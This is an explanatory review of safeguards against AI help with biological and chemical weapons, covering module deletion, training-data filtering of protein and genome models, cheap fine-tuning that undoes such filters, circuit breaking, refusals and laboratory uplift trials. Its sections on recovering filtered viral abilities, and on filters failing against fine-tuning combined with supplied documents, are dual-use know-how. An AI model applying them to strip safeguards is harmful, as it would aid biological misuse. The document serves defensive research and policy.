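A developer could switch modules on for verified users, but could also delete them permanently before releasing open weights. In a July 2026 post on open-weight models, Anthropic mentioned its work with AE Studio as one of the methods that might make such models safer. Deletion protects only the copies that lack the modules, so a thief who stole the complete model from the developer would still get all the dangerous knowledge.

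Roland and colleagues acknowledge that adding GRAM to a commercial training system would take significant effort and make the system more complex. They also don't know whether the modules would stay separate through the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Nobody has tested GRAM on a model close in size to the leading commercial models, and some dual-use knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. Anthropic is not sure whether it will ever use GRAM in a production model.

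## What happens when protein and genome models are filtered

Biologists use specialised AI models that learn from protein and genome sequences instead of prose, and these models, like chatbots, raise concerns about biological weapons. Filtering the training data has become the standard safeguard for them. Many are small enough for researchers to train the same model repeatedly, with and without the data that the filter removes.

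### What the models predict

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 standard amino acids. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings by predicting hidden letters from the rest. A genome model learns in a similar way from DNA, which has four letters.

The model learns patterns that evolution has left in the sequences. If nearly every known version of a protein has the same amino acid at one position, a change there probably damages the protein, and the model will rate the altered version as unlikely. Researchers can use these ratings to estimate a mutation's effect before doing an experiment. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues used a genome model to help classify variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. The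 concern is that someone could use similar predictions to choose changes that make a virus more dangerous.

Developers usually release protein and genome models with open weights. For example, Brixi and colleagues published Evo 2's weights, code and training data so that other scientists could build on them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), these models are also smaller than leading language models, which makes them easier to train, share and modify.

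Users can easily remove classifiers from an openly released model, and a model that only completes sequences receives no written requests to refuse. Filtering the training data does not rely on a separate safeguard that users could switch off. Protein and genome data are also easier to filter than web text, because biologists label sequences with the organism they came from. AISI notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights.

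### The filters on Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. They kept bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2 predicted the excluded viruses' genomes poorly, and that its ratings of mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with the mutations' measured effects.

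The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed sequences unique to viruses and sequences from the US government's list of closely regulated pathogens and toxins. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) reports that they also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins. This filtering made the model much worse at predicting mutation effects in viral proteins and did little harm elsewhere.

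These checks covered the models as released. In 2025, two teams used the seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 to test whether fine-tuning could restore what filtering had kept out.

Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on genomes from human-infecting viruses and tested it on others it had not been trained on. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of letters the model is choosing between. Since DNA has four letters, a model that guesses at random has a perplexity of 4. Before fine-tuning, Evo 2's median perplexity on the test genomes was 3.83, barely better than guessing. Fine-tuning lowered it to 3.55. A control model fine-tuned on bacteriophages scored 3.73. With only 12 test genomes, the difference between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant.

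The fine-tuned model also became slightly better than chance at identifying mutations that help an unfamiliar virus evade antibodies. It scored 0.59 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1, while an existing specialised tool scored 0.8. Black and colleagues had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so they couldn't tell how much of the missing ability fine-tuning had restored. They didn't test whether the model could design sequences. Limited computing power also forced them to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could read, which may have weakened it.

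In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) built BioRiskEval, a set of tests that measure how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations and the severity of disease. They found that fine-tuning Evo 2 on some viruses for less than an hour on one high-end chip improved its predictions for a closely related species left out of the training. The improvement carried over much less well to more distant relatives, with no significant gain in one of two cases. After about 29 hours of chip time, the correlation between Evo 2's predictions and measured mutation effects rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of an unfiltered protein model.

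Wei and colleagues also reported that Evo 2 contained some of this information before any fine-tuning. A simple statistical readout of its internal activity, fitted to a small share of the laboratory results, reached a correlation of 0.159. They concluded that harmful knowledge had survived the filter. But Evo 2 scored only 53% higher than the best result from the same readout on Llama 3.1, a chat model that isn't designed for DNA, so Llama's best was about 0.10. Much of Evo 2's score may therefore have come from fitting the readout rather than from what Evo 2 had learned about viruses. Some of the rest could reflect general rules of protein chemistry, which a model can learn from any organism.

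BioRiskEval tested only one filtered model, and its data on disease severity covered only influenza A. The unfiltered protein model used for comparison also had a different design and different training data. In a later summary, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson described a correlation of around 0.2 as far too low for reliable misuse.

### Twin models with and without viruses

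To measure what a filter removes, researchers need two models that differ only in their training data. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues made this comparison with 23 protein models of five sizes, from eight million to three billion weights. Each model used the design of ESM-2, a popular protein model, and was trained on about 315 billion tokens. The team compared unfiltered models with models trained under four increasingly broad filters, each of which removed everything the narrower ones did.

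| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of training data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77 |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88 |
| Proteins from eukaryote-infecting viruses | 130,503 | 0.26 |
| Proteins from human-infecting viruses | 55,929 | 0.11 |

The researchers used two even narrower groups, pathogens on official control lists and influenza A, only for testing. At the three-billion-weight size, they trained only an unfiltered model and models with the two broadest filters.

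The models predicted hidden amino acids, ranked mutations by their effects, and identified pairs of amino acids that lie far apart on the chain but touch when the protein folds.

For the mutation task, the team used results from 217 laboratory experiments, 31 of them on viral proteins. In each experiment, scientists had measured how well many altered versions of a protein worked. The model rated the same versions, and the team compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, this is

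$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of mutations and $d_i$ is the difference between mutation $i$'s place in one ranking and its place in the other. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0 and opposite rankings give −1. Suppose the laboratory ranks five mutations 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

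The next table shows how removing all viral proteins changed performance on viral tests. The prediction error is in nats, the unit of a model's loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

| Weights | Added error on hidden amino acids (nats) | Change in mutation correlation | Change in contact precision (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | No material loss |
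| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | No material loss |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.58 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.70 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.80 |

The largest filtered model's error was 0.173 nats higher than its unfiltered counterpart's, which is equivalent to choosing among about 19% more equally likely amino acids. The changes in mutation correlation were statistically significant only for the two largest model sizes.

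Filtering hardly changed performance on non-viral proteins. The mutation correlation shifted by less than 0.009 at every model size, and the largest model's contact predictions improved by 0.6 points. Filtering protein data did much less unintended damage than using RMU on language models, which badly reduced their performance on ordinary virology.

The gap widened with model size because the unfiltered models improved more. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without a filter and by 0.071 with one. Longer training would probably widen the gap further, because the effect of filtering was still growing when training ended at 150,000 steps. The original ESM-2 was trained for 500,000 steps.

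Broader filters removed more ability, but with diminishing returns. In models with 650 million weights, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but added only about 1.6 times as much error. Removing the extra sequences did almost no harm to non-viral predictions, so a developer would have little performance reason to choose a narrow filter.

### How much of the loss came from one family

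The loss averaged 0.124 but varied widely between viruses. Six of the 31 viral experiments were on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Their correlation fell by 0.342 on average, and they accounted for slightly more than half of the total loss. The other 25 experiments lost about 0.07 on average, and retroviruses were the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of any loss. Nine experiments on influenza's family showed almost no loss (0.018).

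The pattern was stronger when models predicted hidden amino acids. Among viral families with at least 20 test sequences, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the added error in the largest model. The unfiltered model predicted retroviruses far better than any other family, so there was more predictive ability for filtering to prevent.

Little of the error added by filtering came from the groups a safeguard most needs to cover, which weakens the result as evidence of safety. At 650 million weights, pathogens on the control lists accounted for only about 5% of the added error, and influenza A for 0.3%. ESM-2 is relatively poor at predicting viral proteins even without filtering. A design that predicts them better might lose more accuracy when filtered, but the study tested only ESM-2.

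In the two largest models, filtering also worsened predictions for experiments on how well a virus functions more than for experiments on whether a viral protein holds its shape. A model can probably learn more about protein stability than about viral function from non-viral proteins, which a viral filter would leave in the training data.

### The cost of reversing the filter

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral families excluded from their training data. They counted an ability as recovered when the model's average score matched that of the unfiltered version, and estimated the cost of fine-tuning at a rate of $4 per hour for a high-end chip.

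| Weights | Cost to recover prediction of hidden amino acids | Cost to recover prediction of mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under $1 | Under $1 |
| 150 million | About $1 | Under $1 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 |

The ranges reflect how often the team checked the models. Even the largest models recovered fully after training on no more than about 0.4% as much text as pretraining used.

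The total cost of reversing the filter by fine-tuning rose with model size. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need less fine-tuning because they learn more from each example. The larger models did improve faster, but they also had more to recover. If the cost keeps rising, reversing a filter could become expensive for much larger models, though a hundredfold increase would still bring it to no more than $8,000, which many organisations could afford.

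Recovery slightly raised the error on non-viral proteins, by 0.011 to 0.026 nats at 650 million weights. On some individual experiments, the recovered model still scored below the unfiltered model, by up to 0.136. But when the team trained both models further on laboratory measurements, their results were almost identical, so the recovery was more than superficial.

The largest filtered model regained some viral ability when the team trained it on permitted data, namely laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model on one set of viral experiments and 33% on another. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead.

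These figures have several limits. The team trained each model from only one random starting point (seed), so differences between model sizes could partly reflect chance. It tested only one way of restoring the ability, and others might be cheaper. The cost covers computing but not finding and preparing data, an omission the team considered reasonable because most of the relevant protein data is public. Above all, the tests are proxies for capability. No established method converts a change in correlation into a change in the risk of an outbreak, so we can't tell how dangerous a model is from the loss of 0.124 or its recovery.

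The team recognised that publishing how little it takes to reverse the filtering could help someone misuse a model, so it withheld the models' weights, the filtered and removed data, and the fine-tuning code.

### Controlling the data or the models

Maiwald and colleagues infer that governments or developers may also need to control access to the models or to the removed data, because the filters were so easy to reverse. They consider data controls promising, since the models mostly needed sequences from a viral family to predict that family well. A narrower filter hardly reduced performance on the viral families it left in the training data, so restricting data on a few families might do little harm to other research.

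*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling access to biological data by sorting it into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest level, which covers the vast majority of data, would have no restrictions. The highest would cover data that could teach a model how changes to a potential pandemic virus make it spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity. Approved scientists would work with the most sensitive data in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. The operator could also forbid them to take away the weights of a model trained there.

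The proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak, when rapid sharing can save lives. In a related proposal, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) argues for restricting only a narrow set of pathogen data and reviewing the restrictions regularly, since open data has generally served science well.

Bloomfield and colleagues focus on new data before it becomes generally available, so their controls would do little about sequences that are already public, like those Maiwald and colleagues used. The case for controls is stronger for future laboratory measurements of what viral mutations do. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that models need such measurements to acquire the most worrying abilities, but acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models can do this well, the levels would need revision.

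Controlling the models would not depend on that assumption. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes matching access to each tool's risk and verifying that users are legitimate. This would also allow some oversight of how people use the tools, but the riskiest ones could no longer be downloaded without restriction. Scientists would lose some freedom to adapt those tools, including for vaccine design. Black and colleagues note that speed in vaccine design matters most during an epidemic.

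### What carries over to language models

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models in the protein study, as it did in Rathi and Radford's work on medical text and in the GRAM experiments. The trend is more credible because it appeared in such different data, although none of these models was close to the size of a leading chatbot.

The results on durability are less consistent. In the protein study, larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining data to recover the filtered ability, whereas Rathi and Radford found the opposite for language models. Fine-tuning on permitted data also restored some of the protein models' viral ability, but O'Brien and colleagues saw no recovery when they trained filtered language models on harmless text.

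Computing was also a minor obstacle for O'Brien and colleagues' language model, but data is probably a bigger obstacle for language models than for protein models, because protein sequences come in a standard format with labels. The protein result therefore shows that filtering gives little protection once suitable data is available, but it can't show how hard it would be to assemble such data for a chatbot.

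Unlike language models, the ESM-2 models were not built to use information from a prompt or search tool. Some newer protein models, however, look up related sequences while making a prediction. Maiwald and colleagues warn that filtering may be less effective for those models because they could get the missing viral information without fine-tuning.

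## What knowledge removal cannot cover and refusals still must

Language models can also get missing information without fine-tuning. A user can paste a document into the prompt, and many AI systems search the web. Filtering controls only what a model learns in training, so it has no effect on information the model receives later.

### Hazardous material in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models on 1,000 new multiple-choice questions about biological threats. A language model wrote each question from the abstract of a paper that WMDP's creators had marked as relevant. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could answer from memory and a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The closed-book version of the test gave the models only the questions, and the open-book version added the abstract to the prompt.

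The filtered models, like the unfiltered model, did well on the open-book test. Filtering had left them without knowledge of the subject, but they could still use the information the test provided.

This was an easy test, because the model only had to find an answer in a short passage. Helping someone apply a paper also means filling in what the paper leaves out and working out why an attempt failed. A filtered model might do this badly because it lacks the background knowledge. But the tested models were small and had no chat training. Today's leading models are far better at working from long documents, so a large filtered model could probably do more with a hazardous paper than the tested models could.

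The person must also have the paper, which rules out anyone who couldn't find it or recognise its importance. A model with a search tool might do both for them. Filtering therefore protects less against misuse of information that is easy to find online.

A classifier on the developer's servers can screen a pasted document or retrieved web page along with the user's question and block the answer. This makes it a good complement to filtering for models that developers serve themselves.

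### Filtering combined with circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to close this gap inside the model. They applied circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of chosen subjects, to the filtered models. Models with both protections resisted answering the biology questions correctly even when the prompt contained the answer.

When the methods were used separately, circuit breaking kept scores lower than filtering did if the prompt included example questions with their answers. Filtering did better, on average, against prompts optimized by an automated search to draw out correct answers. Across all the attacks, the combination was more resistant than either method alone.

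However, none of the models withstood fine-tuning followed by an open-book test. Fine-tuning can undo circuit breaking, and the document provided in the test then supplies the knowledge that filtering removed. Combining filtering with circuit breaking therefore helps against people who can only send prompts, but much less against someone who can change the weights and already has the material.

Circuit breaking may also give useless answers to legitimate users, such as a biosafety officer who pastes in a paper and asks for a summary, because it responds to the subject and not to the person's reason for asking. With a classifier, the developer can exempt that officer, or at least explain why the request was blocked.

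### Where dangerous biology meets ordinary biology

Removal works best when developers can separate dangerous knowledge from the rest of biology. Li and colleagues designed the WMDP test mainly around knowledge that would help an attacker. They avoided defensive subjects such as biosafety because removing those could harm legitimate users. The test still covers viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into cells and are important in gene therapy. Li and colleagues judged that giving the general public this knowledge would bring little benefit and could do harm, but a medical researcher might reasonably want a model that has it.

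Tests of RMU and SGTM showed that removal does most of its unintended damage in the subjects closest to the forget domain. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the strictness of their CBRN filter. The main drawback of filtering too aggressively was the loss of harmless chemistry and biology.

These tests group questions by subject, so they can't show how well a method separates dangerous virology from harmless virology. A model could lose half its virology score because it forgot the dangerous half, the harmless half or some of each.

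Marshall and colleagues argue that the dangerous part is a tiny fraction of a literature of tens of millions of articles. They propose using BioTIER's three tiers to decide what to remove as well as what to refuse. Developers would exclude only the strictest tier from training data and keep the second tier in models reserved for verified scientists.

This would do less damage than removing all of virology, but refusals or identity checks would still have to protect the second tier. Developers would also have to decide where the strictest tier ends. Marshall and colleagues describe the current boundary as "a gradient, not a solid line". Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

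### Specialist work by general reasoning

Some dangerous abilities may come from general skill rather than a particular set of documents. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models can design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. Biologists usually use specialised models for this work.

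凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes two rounds of laboratory tests. In the first, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five target proteins, starting from the targets' three-dimensional structures. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound, including at least one for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a 19% success rate.

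In the second round, the models rewrote parts of existing antibodies and nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins. Of 182 redesigned nanobody sequences, 128 (70%) bound to their targets, as did 179 of 272 antibody fragments (66%). The higher rates make sense because the models started from proteins that already worked. In a separate computer test, OpenAI's newest internal model met the design requirements 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. No laboratory experiment has confirmed that result.

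These results concern useful proteins, not weapons, but they raise a problem for filtering. If a developer removes papers about a particular virus or toxin, the model mostly keeps its skills in programming, geometry and general protein chemistry, and a capable model may be able to do specialist work with those skills alone. The published filtering experiments on language models, by O'Brien and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford, did not test whether filtering limits this ability. They measured recall of facts and prediction of text, in models far weaker than GPT-6.

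A filtered chatbot might also use an unfiltered specialised tool. Marshall and colleagues mention a test called ABLE that measures how well language models use protein design tools. A model using such a tool needs to know how to run it and interpret its output, but the tool supplies much of the biology.

Refusals and classifiers can respond to the purpose of a design request, whatever knowledge or tools the model would use to fulfil it. They may miss a harmful request if the user hides its purpose, since many steps in protein design look the same whether the goal is a drug or something harmful.

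### The thin evidence on chemistry

Most research on removing dangerous knowledge concerns biology. Li and colleagues left chemistry out of their unlearning because they doubted that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks, but they did not test this judgement with an experiment.

Their doubt is reasonable. The questions cover every stage of making and using a chemical weapon, including obtaining materials and avoiding detection, so some of the relevant knowledge isn't chemistry. Much of the rest is about the ordinary properties of compounds, which students and industrial chemists also need to know. A model may also be able to work out some answers from general chemical principles, which would make removing documents about particular compounds less effective.

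The test is also less precise for chemistry because it has only 408 chemistry questions. A model that guesses every answer would score between about 21% and 29% on them 95 times out of 100, compared with about 23% to 27% on the larger biology set. A small change in a chemistry score is therefore weak evidence that a method has worked.

Chen and colleagues' CBRN filter did cover chemistry, and it lowered accuracy on WMDP questions by about three points. But they reported no separate score for chemistry, which makes up about a quarter of WMDP's combined biology and chemistry questions. If they used all of those questions, a drop of just under four points in biology could account for the whole decline, with no change in chemistry accuracy.

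Other experiments provide even less evidence about chemical weapons. The strict filter in the Wikipedia experiment removed ordinary chemistry articles, GRAM had no chemistry module, and O'Brien and colleagues filtered and tested only biology.

The evidence on refusals is somewhat better. Meta tested Muse Spark Contemplating directly on requests about chemical agents, and the model refused nearly all of them. This doesn't show how it would respond to a persistent attacker. For now, developers have much more reason to rely on refusals and classifiers than on removal for chemistry.

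### Whether a model that lacks knowledge refuses worse

If developers need both removal and refusals, removal might interfere with refusals. A model that was never trained on text about a dangerous subject may not recognise it, and so may answer when it should refuse.

Research on toxic language gave some support to this concern. According to Rathi and Radford, Longpre and colleagues (2024) and a different Li and colleagues (2025) found that reducing toxic text in pretraining could make it harder to train a model to respond properly to toxic requests. O'Brien and colleagues describe related work by Maini and colleagues (2025), in which models trained on filtered data and then given safety training were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. These researchers suspected that a model needs some exposure to harmful text to learn not to produce it.

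Rathi and Radford tested whether the same was true of missing knowledge. They further trained chat versions of their largest models to refuse common health questions while answering ordinary requests. Medicine again stood in for dangerous biology. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds and repeated the training three times from different random starting points.

| Training data | Refusals of new health questions | Refusals of new ordinary requests |
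|---|---|---|
| Medical tokens removed | Twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Medical tokens visible, but not learned from | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | None |
| Medical documents removed | Only slightly more often than ordinary requests | Nearly as often as health questions |

Filtering therefore improved refusals only when it removed individual medical tokens. Removing whole documents, as O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. did, made it hard for the model to learn which questions to refuse. A developer that filters documents would need to check for this, since the model could refuse many harmless requests.

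Rathi and Radford suggest that a model trained without medical tokens can learn the simple rule of refusing when the words are unfamiliar. This rule wouldn't work for toxic language, because a toxic sentence can consist entirely of words that the model has often seen in harmless text. The model has to recognise how the words combine.

Their other tests are consistent with this explanation. They trained simple detectors on the models' internal activity to distinguish medical from non-medical text. The detectors worked almost as well on filtered models as on the unfiltered one, and the gap narrowed as the models got larger. But the detectors did much worse on filtered models when they had to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model may have enough information to place a question within a removed subject, but not to identify which part it concerns.

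That would be enough for a policy of refusing everything in the removed subject. It would cause problems if a developer removed all of virology but wanted the model to answer questions about vaccines and refuse questions about making viruses more dangerous.

The experiment used small models and everyday health questions, so it can't show how a large model would handle requests about weapons. It also didn't test refusals when the prompt contained a relevant document. That is the most important case for a filtered model, because the document could give it the knowledge needed for a harmful answer.

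Refusals are useful even when the model lacks dangerous knowledge. Some of Rathi and Radford's filtered models produced fluent but false statements when answering medical questions. After a clear refusal, an ordinary user would know to look elsewhere.

### From test scores to laboratory work

Most evidence on removal consists of test scores, which don't show how much a model would help someone in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that help directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

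The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were turned off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but were not taught how to do the experiments.

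The five tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

| | Internet only (%) | Internet and AI models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, researchers' planning assumption | 18.8 | 40.4 |
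| Core tasks, average forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0 | 27.0 |
| Core tasks, actual result | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3 | 68.8 |
| Growing cells, participants who completed the programme | 62.5 | 79.7 |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

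The AI group did show some signs of benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the comparison group, and the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest harm) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the models probably had no large effect at the time.

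The clearest benefit was in growing cells, a routine skill in medical research. A filter aimed at dangerous virology would leave most knowledge of this skill in the model, and removing it would make the model much less useful to biologists. If general laboratory help turns out to be an important part of the risk, developers will need safeguards that depend on who is asking and what they are trying to do.

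On computer-based tasks, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Part of the gap between the two studies may come from hands-on skill, which is hard to learn from text. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

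But wrong advice also held people back. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the DNA-assembly task using chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used suitable materials and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 41% of those 29 succeeded.

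The 29 may have been more skilled to begin with, so better advice wouldn't necessarily have raised everyone's success rate to 41%. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes they had identified, so the trial is poor evidence of how much current models could help a novice.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue more generally that society shouldn't rely on laboratory inexperience for protection. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience rather than an experiment. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the trial's researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher, but almost no one completed the full set of core tasks.

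Someone who completed those tasks would still be far from causing an outbreak. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project from start to finish. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a future trial showing a fivefold benefit from AI would be associated with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate illustrates why a large change in laboratory success, or in a WMDP score, need not mean an equally large change in risk.

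A similar trial could compare people using a filtered model with people using an otherwise identical unfiltered one. That would measure how much practical help removal prevents, which multiple-choice tests cannot do. METR (2026) estimates that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year. That cost is comparable to developing a major biology test, but a new trial would have to finish sooner to produce results before the models it tested were out of date.
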